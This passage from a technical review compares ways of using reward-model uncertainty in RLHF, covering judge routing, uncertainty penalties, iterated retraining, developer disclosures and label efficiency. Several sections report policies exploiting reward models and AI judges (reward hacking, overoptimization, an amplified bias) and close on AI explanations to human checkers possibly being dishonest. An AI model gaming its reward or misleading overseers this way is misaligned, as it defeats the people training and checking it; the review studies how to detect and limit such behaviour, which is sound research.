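| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |

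Choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random in eight of the nine comparisons, so it probably helps a little. But the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points either way, and the largest gain over training without a judge is only 1.7 points. Two of the three policies trained with random routing scored below the one trained without a judge. Better verdicts on random pairs are unlikely to make a policy worse, so those gaps may be mostly noise. Alternatively, turning every narrow win into a two-point difference may do some harm.

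The experiment also provides little evidence about overoptimization. At 256 prompts per batch, the run had only 76 batches, while the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues lasted 3,000 steps. Xu and colleagues also report scores only for the finished policies. A threshold of 1.35 sent about a quarter of the benchmark pairs to the judge but only 6.6% of the policy's own pairs, so the policy's responses were evidently similar to the reward model's training data. In a longer run, the policy might move further from that data and need more judge calls. Testing whether routing limits overoptimization would require such a run.

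### Penalise, relabel or route

Response B from the earlier example beat A on average score but lost under the variance penalty. A developer can treat it in three ways.

| | Penalise it | Label it and retrain | Route it to a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Little or no extra computing for last-layer uncertainty; several models for a full ensemble | A person's time, plus retraining | One judge call for every such pair |
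| When the policy benefits | At once | After retraining | At once |
| If B is good | The policy moves towards A and loses the improvement | The reward model learns to credit B and similar responses | The policy moves towards B, but the reward model stays unsure |
| If B is bad | The policy avoids B if the penalty is large enough | The reward model is right in future, but the policy may exploit B in the meantime | The policy moves away from B, but the reward model stays unsure |

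The largest run by Xu and colleagues made 21,363 judge calls. Labelling as many pairs by hand would take about 700 hours at two minutes per comparison. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the cost of GPT-6 with low reasoning at about $12 per 1,000 judgements. At that price, the whole run would now cost roughly $260. Speed may be a tighter limit than price. Xu and colleagues could send 200 requests a minute, so judging all of the roughly 117,000 pairs would have taken almost ten hours, compared with less than two for the uncertain ones.

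Routing therefore looks better than a penalty when a judge is clearly more accurate than the reward model and fast enough to keep up with training, but a penalty is still useful when no such judge exists. Human labels make most sense for errors that will recur often, since correcting the reward model once then avoids many calls to the judge, or for subjects that people know better than the judge does.

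Relabelling can also be too slow if the policy quickly learns to exploit an error in the reward model. *CoRe* (2026) studied a video generator trained against a fixed reward model and found that, within a few hundred updates, the generator's output left the region where the scores were reliable. The paper argues that rounds of new labels and retraining can't keep pace, so its method continually refits the reward model on the generator's current output.

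### Does repeated retraining reduce overoptimization?

Iterated RLHF repeatedly labels the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model, and then optimizes the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts and trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty weak enough to let overoptimization appear.

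In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version Wolf and colleagues tried.

Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best. By the fourth round, the reward model had four times as much data as in the first, so the extra labels could account for part of the improvement. But reward models trained on only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, which suggests that it helps to label what the policy currently produces. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons is weak, and later rounds would improve less on a stronger first model.

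Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting from the original policy in every round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved. They attribute this to the policy's responses having become too uniform, which left few better responses for training to reinforce. Routing has an advantage here because it can correct a reward before the policy learns from the error.

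Frequent updates don't guarantee stability either, since the online policies that Asghari and colleagues trained collapsed without the affirmative nudge. They note that retraining from scratch helps more the more often it is done, but soon takes too much compute.

*Cooper* (2025) reports a clearer success on mathematics. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% after about 120 training steps, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. Updating the reward model alongside the policy avoided this collapse, and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Stopping the first run before the collapse would have given about the same accuracy on this test.

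New labels can also be uninformative about the habit that needs correcting. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed an unwanted bias that RLHF amplified until it appeared in nearly every response. Later rounds of retraining suppressed the bias, but the policy lost some of its gains in win rate. By that stage, most new comparisons had the bias in both responses, so they no longer rewarded it but also gave the reward model no information about how much worse it made a response.

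Some retraining needs no new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. Policies trained this way kept improving after ordinary PPO had stagnated. But the method only reweights existing comparisons, so it can't provide evidence about kinds of responses missing from the data.

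### Confident errors and errors by the judge

A router never sends a case to the better judge when the reward model is confident but wrong. In the answer-length example, the reward models made nearly the same error, so a router based on disagreement would let them score long answers. A router based on distance from the training data might flag an answer far longer than any in the comparisons, but it would still miss a mistake the reward models learned from those comparisons.

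In the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style. The reward model built by Xu and colleagues got only 44.9% of these pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When 2.0% of all RM-Bench pairs went to the judge, accuracy on the hard pairs was 45.5% if the pairs sent were chosen by uncertainty and 45.6% if they were chosen at random. When 10.7% went to the judge, accuracy was 49.2% with uncertainty and 48.0% with random choice. The uncertainty estimate became clearly useful only at higher call rates, but the policy runs sent between 6.6% and 18.3% of their pairs to the judge.

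A different measure of confidence has the same weakness. Li, Miao and colleagues studied JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Across pairs of one error and one correct verdict, JEV was less confident in the error 84% of the time when the two answers it was judging had matching styles, but 76% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborately written.

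Having a judge check every response, however certain the reward model is, can catch confident errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the judge looks for known tricks, while another language model searches the policy's output for new ones to add to the list. Sending the judge a small random sample along with the uncertain pairs would take fewer calls. A 2% sample of the 117,000 pairs would add about 2,300 calls, and an error affecting a tenth of all pairs would turn up in about 230 of them.

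The judge also has to be right where the reward model is wrong. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 95.5% and the reward model alone 95.8%, but sending the reward model's uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to 98.3%, so the two must have made different errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much less variety in judges' errors. They compared two inexpensive judges, JEV and a similar model, with larger language models on tasks with human ratings. On JEV's most confident errors, the larger models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. For the other inexpensive judge, the figure was 86.5%. Sending more of the confident cases to the larger models would therefore have corrected very few errors. Some of the agreement may have arisen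 because the human raters followed conventions that the models hadn't been told about. Also, neither inexpensive judge was an ordinary reward model.

Li, Miao and colleagues had better results on pairs where one answer could usually be identified as correct. They sent 31% of 1,610 pairs from JEV to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of tasks, the combination matched GPT-6 but had to send it 74% of the pairs. Both studies tested judges on fixed responses, which is easier than judging a policy that is learning from the verdicts.

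A policy can also exploit a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with small non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards while a much larger judge's ratings of them collapsed. Policies trained with small reasoning judges did better, but the larger judge's ratings of them still declined as training continued. With routing, the policy could drift towards responses that the reward model is unsure of and the judge overrates.

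The system built by Xu and colleagues does not protect against this, because it treats every win the judge awards the same way, however uncertain the judgment. They propose measuring the judge's uncertainty too and sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) had already done this for evaluation, using a chain of judges with confidence thresholds that guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. If the thresholds are set before policy training, that guarantee may no longer hold once the policy's responses change.

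A better judge may also improve training less than its accuracy suggests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates substantial error in the rewards, which would fit the small policy gains that Xu and colleagues found. But the paper uses a leading language model's judgments as the standard for correctness, so it doesn't count mistakes that the cheap verifiers share with that model.

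## Which use dominates in practice

Which of the two uses of reward-model uncertainty dominates depends on whether the comparison is based on how often developers disclose them, how well training libraries support them, how much researchers study them, or how large a benefit they bring. Each basis is reasonable, and the answers differ.

### What developers disclose

Neither use appears in recent accounts of how six developers trained their released models. Some of these developers no longer train the kind of reward model that both uses were designed for.

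DeepSeek is the clearest case. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it divides tasks by how easy they are to check. Rule-based verifiers and test cases supply the reward for the easy ones. For the rest, the policy itself judges responses against a rubric (a written list of criteria), replacing the usual reward model trained on many human comparisons. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its writing. DeepSeek claims that this works better and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, which leaves few labels for active selection to save. But a policy that judges responses like its own may well overlook its own faults, so it could still need some guard against overoptimization.

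DeepSeek trains separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trains one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. This last stage has no reward to exploit, but the final model can still learn bad behavior from a specialist.

JetBrains used no learned rewards in the reinforcement learning for Mellum 2. It didn't need a reward model because a program can check the answer to every prompt in the training data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites the noise in such models as a reason to avoid them.

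Rufus-Air's training was closer to ordinary RLHF. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), its developers trained the policy on the raw score from an open 8-billion-parameter reward model in the Skywork family, minus a penalty proportional to the response's length. They collected no new human labels. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dialogue dataset, and used its preference labels only to analyse the data.

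An uncertainty penalty should in theory help here, since the reward model is fixed and no new labels will correct it, but estimating the uncertainty can be difficult in practice. Last-layer uncertainty requires the features of the reward model's training data, which a developer who downloads a finished model may not have. An ensemble requires several reward models with a common zero point. A length penalty requires neither, and it can correct an error that ensembles miss. In the earlier example of a 550-word answer, subtracting 0.02 points per word would remove the 8-point error, which a variance penalty barely reduced. However, the same subtraction would also remove the real advantage of a 150-word answer over a 50-word one, and a length penalty only works if the developer already knows that length is the problem.

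Apple's method comes closest to using uncertainty. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a second reward model that Apple used only to choose prompts for policy training. Extra output heads estimate "cohesion", Apple's term for whether people's labels agree with the rankings and helpfulness ratings derived from the reward model's predictions. An algorithm then compares prompts with similar meanings and keeps those with the highest cohesion.

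Apple's rule is closer to caution than to label selection, because it trains the policy on prompts where the reward model seems reliable. A developer choosing what to label might well prefer prompts where labels and predictions disagree, since the reward model may have more to learn from them. But cohesion can also be low because people disagree with one another, so it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. The rule also leaves out whole prompts instead of lowering the reward of doubtful responses.

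The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) chose response pairs the same way for every prompt when it built preference data for its open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. Melikidze and colleagues criticise this approach because it does not account for uncertainty about the quality of the responses, and so uses labels on trivial comparisons. For Olmo 3, Ai2 paired a large model's answers with a small model's, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, a method that also uses no uncertainty estimate.

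Google discloses the least about its rewards. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction tuning as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. The rest of that section covers data filtering and formatting.

The table lists the models with the newest first. None of the accounts describes an ensemble, an uncertainty penalty or uncertainty-based selection.

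| Developer and model | Source of rewards or preferences | Choice of prompts or comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rufus-Air | Open reward model, minus a length penalty | Existing prompts, no new comparisons |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Similar to Gemma 3 | Filters for unsafe, personal and duplicated examples |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Automatic checks; the policy as judge | Tasks with rubrics, few human annotations |
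| JetBrains, Mellum 2 | Automatic checks | Prompts with checkable answers |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Larger model's answer assumed better | Large model against small one |
| Apple, 2025 models | Reward model trained on preference data | Prompts with high cohesion |
| Ai2, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 | Language model as judge | Same rule for every prompt |

DeepSeek and JetBrains both use versions of GRPO. The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula measures how much the responses differ in quality, not errors in the reward, though it is easy to mistake for uncertainty. If a program marks two of four answers right and two wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5, even if there is no doubt about any of the marks.

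Developers may use ensembles or active selection without mentioning them. Technical reports leave out a great deal, and Asghari and colleagues withheld details even from a research paper. The best-known descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2022 and are not a reliable guide to how these companies train their models now. OpenAI had labelers rank all the responses it showed them for each InstructGPT prompt. Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which Liu and colleagues describe as using a language model to choose the better of two responses.

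### Libraries and research

Training libraries provide little evidence of either use. Liu and colleagues describe TRL, part of the Hugging Face ecosystem, as one of the most widely used libraries for this kind of training, and list PPO, DPO and GRPO among the methods it supports. They also mention trlX, which provides RLHF infrastructure, and DeepSpeed-Chat, which provides a complete large-scale pipeline. The standard forms of PPO, DPO and GRPO include neither an uncertainty penalty nor a rule for choosing comparisons.

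However, a developer may not need special library support for either method. A penalty changes the reward that the training algorithm receives. Developers can select comparisons by uncertainty while building the dataset, so the library receives only the finished comparisons. A missing feature would therefore be weak evidence that developers don't use a method.

Researchers have released more specialised tools. Melikidze and colleagues published their selection pipeline and the datasets it produced. Others can use the pipeline with different selection rules and uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a common framework for reward models that estimate uncertainty. It cites papers on active preference learning and the penalty developed by Zhai and colleagues, which suggests that some researchers treat the two uses as parts of one subject.

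Selection gets more attention in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Its section on active learning cites eight papers, dated 2023 to 2026, on choosing comparisons, and three others that deal only with choosing annotators. The section on reward hacking cites four papers, from 2024 and 2025, on ensembles or cautious objectives, and one on weight averaging. These counts cover only two sections of one survey, and it is written for statisticians, who may be more interested in experimental design than other researchers are.

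Other papers' citations reflect their subjects even more strongly. Melikidze and colleagues, who study selection, cite six papers on selection and one on uncertainty penalties in their discussion of related work. Pan and colleagues, who study how to limit the harm from unreliable rewards, cite work on ensembles, reward shaping and more robust reward models. Both papers are from 2026, so research on both uses is continuing, but their citations don't measure how much research there is on each.

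### Which use has the larger demonstrated benefit

Using uncertainty to select which comparisons to label has larger published gains than using it to penalize rewards. Asghari and colleagues needed about a tenth as many labels as offline RLHF, though better online training accounts for part of that. They report that earlier work on active exploration cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts. The gains from ensemble penalties are harder to separate from those of averaging several reward models, and averaging produced most of the improvement in the best-of-n experiments.

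The two gains are also measured in different units, because selection reaches a given quality with fewer labels, while a penalty aims for higher quality with the same labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1% to their reward model's accuracy. At that rate, using labels two to five times as efficiently would add about 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, and using them ten times as efficiently would add about 3.7. This conversion is rough because it comes from one summarisation task and assumes that a chosen label is worth several random ones at every stage.

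The money saved by using fewer labels depends on the labelling budget. In Lambert's example of a $500,000 labelling contract, halving the number of labels would save $250,000 and cutting it to a fifth would save $400,000, minus the cost of extra computing. A developer that spends $5,000 on labels would save at most $4,000 from the same fivefold reduction, which might not cover the cost of the engineering. The value of an uncertainty penalty depends less on the labelling budget than on how hard the developer optimises the policy.

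If a team's results have already levelled off, it may be able to cut its preference labels at random, without active selection, and lose very little performance. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that large increases in preference data brought only insignificant gains with current RLHF methods, though they take this as a reason to look for methods that make better use of data.

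Using uncertainty to select which comparisons to label is less dependable than its best results suggest, since random selection did as well or better in several experiments. Uncertainty penalties are sensitive to tuning, and they help less when the KL penalty is well chosen. None of the experiments by Coste, Zhang, Asghari or Melikidze and their colleagues divided a fixed budget between the two uses, so developers have no direct comparison to guide their spending.

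### A system that uses uncertainty only to choose labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind described no uncertainty penalty in their system, although they could easily have included one. The system's hundred-member ensemble already scored the candidate responses, so calculating the spread of scores for each response would have taken little extra computing.

They controlled the policy by other means. One was a KL penalty measured from a moving anchor instead of a fixed reference policy. With θ for the policy's parameters and θ̄ for the anchor's, the anchor changes after each update as follows:

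$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad 0<\eta<1$$

If η were 0.99, the anchor would be an average of past policies that were about 100 updates old on average. Because the anchor follows the policy, this penalty mainly limits how fast the policy moves, unlike an ordinary KL penalty. It measures the divergence from the anchor to the policy, the reverse of the usual direction, so it is largest when the policy stops producing tokens that the anchor would produce.

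The anchor alone didn't prevent late collapse. Preventing it took the affirmative nudge, which changes the signal used to update the policy but doesn't change the reward model. This suggests that at least part of the collapse came from how the updates worked rather than from inflated scores. If so, a better uncertainty estimate might not have prevented it.

Leaving out a penalty also fits the theory, which favours caution mainly when no new labels will follow. Most developers in the table above seem to be in that position, because their accounts don't describe a steady stream of new comparisons.

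The experiment shows that a full RLHF system can work well without an uncertainty penalty. It doesn't show that a penalty would have failed, since Asghari and colleagues don't report trying one, or that Google trains its released models this way. The materials were fairly close to those of real post-training, because the prompts came from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for that purpose and the simulated labeler was trained on real human feedback. Unlike human labelers, though, the simulated labeler could answer at once.

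That speed could be hard to match with people. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and the models have to be updated after each one. Lambert's example contract delivers six weekly batches, which would be about 3,300 labels each. Clarke found that selection worked less well even when he chose ten pairs at a time. If a pool of labelers returned every batch within an hour, 313 rounds would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. Developers can arrange this, but it requires a different kind of contract, and that inconvenience may be one reason their reports don't mention active selection.

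### What reduces the demand for both

Verifiable rewards most reduce the need for both uses, because they leave no learned reward model to guard against or improve. Liu and colleagues point out that training can still be difficult because correct answers may be rare. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, sixteen attempts have a 15% chance of including a correct answer, and when every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce.

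Developers therefore have reason to choose problems by difficulty. JetBrains, for example, gave the reasoning version of Mellum 2 harder tasks than the ordinary version. But a 50% success rate can be an accurate measurement of what the policy can do, so choosing problems this way doesn't depend on epistemic uncertainty about the reward.

AI judges reduce the need to save labels because their labels are cheap. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback has matched human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, although many systems keep some human supervision to guard against the judge's biases. Cheap labels can also make uncertainty estimates misleading. An ensemble trained on a million AI labels may predict the judge's preferences with little uncertainty, even if people don't share those preferences.

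AI judges don't remove the need to limit overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies with language-model judges of the same size. The policy trained with a judge that was fine-tuned for the task and reasoned before answering peaked at 803 on the paper's gold Elo rating, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the policy at its peak would beat its later version about 85% of the time. By then it had also fallen behind a policy trained with the same kind of judge without fine-tuning, rated 542.

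A fine-tuned judge that answered without reasoning did better. Its policy peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the version without fine-tuning, and stayed ahead throughout. In a separate test, the judge that was most accurate on fixed responses was not always the best for training. A developer therefore can't rule out overoptimization just by picking the most accurate judge.

Some of these systems also use uncertainty to avoid unnecessary computing. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a judge that reasons at length only when an internal measure shows that it is uncertain. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.2% on RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues had a similar aim when they sent only uncertain pairs to a larger judge.

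Some developers skip the separate reward model by using DPO, which also removes the most obvious place to estimate reward uncertainty. Liu and colleagues think a separate reward model can be better when labels are scarce or the assumptions behind DPO may be wrong. Results from Asghari and colleagues support this. When they trained the policy directly on preference labels, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method that used a reward model.

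Simpler regularization partly replaces reward-model uncertainty as a way to limit overoptimization. Common methods include length penalties, KL penalties and choosing the best saved version of the policy. For their offline baseline, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts. This approach needs a trustworthy judge for the test, but it can detect a decline even when the cause is unknown.

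Better labelers can also substitute for better-chosen comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which annotator j has a reliability βⱼ:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

In this model, the information in a label is proportional to βⱼ²p(1−p). For two responses of nearly equal quality, an annotator with β = 2 provides about four times as much information as one with β = 1. That gain is similar to the savings reported for active selection, and it may require only a good screening test. Some methods combine the two approaches by choosing the comparison and the annotator together. A single reliability score is a simplification, because someone who is good at judging code may be poor at judging medical advice.

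### Cheaper alignment or faster capability gains

A developer can use label efficiency to save money or to try to train a better model. Suppose it planned to buy 200,000 labels and learns that 20,000 chosen ones would work as well. It could buy only the 20,000 and get the same model for a tenth of the labelling cost, which makes existing alignment work cheaper. Or it could still buy 200,000 and try to get a better model, which may also make the model more capable.

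Asghari and colleagues claim both benefits. They write that gathering more informative data can help models learn new capabilities faster, as well as the human preferences that should guide their use. They also call efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence".

Their experiment doesn't separate the two. The prompts included coding, mathematics and science as well as writing, and the win rate combined everything that the simulated labeler preferred. In one of their examples, a word problem about walking speed, the policy from offline RLHF made an algebra mistake and got the wrong answer, while the policy from the active method answered correctly and more briefly. The correct answer looks like a gain in capability, but one example can't show how common such gains were. Melikidze and colleagues provide somewhat broader evidence, since their DRTS rule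 improved mathematics scores by more than twice as much as random selection did.

In many of the runs by Oh and colleagues, preference training changed benchmark accuracy by less than a percentage point, which fits their suggestion that it mainly adjusts style. If that is right, better preference labels would improve a model's behavior more than its capabilities. The spread of verifiable rewards also supports this view, since it leaves people to judge mainly tone, helpfulness and safety.

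Even then, saving labels improves safety only if the developer uses the savings for that purpose. An uncertainty rule selects the comparisons that the reward model predicts least confidently, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. A hundred labels might go to the best way to phrase a birthday message and none to a dangerous medical error that the reward model confidently scores as good advice. A developer who cares more about dangerous mistakes has to choose prompts that could reveal them or give those comparisons extra weight.

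Labels may also become harder to obtain for a reason that better selection of comparisons can't fix. Asghari and colleagues expect some responses to become too complex for people to compare unaided. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. Choosing comparisons well would still save that person's time, but the label's accuracy would depend on whether the explanation was honest and whether the person could spot its flaws.
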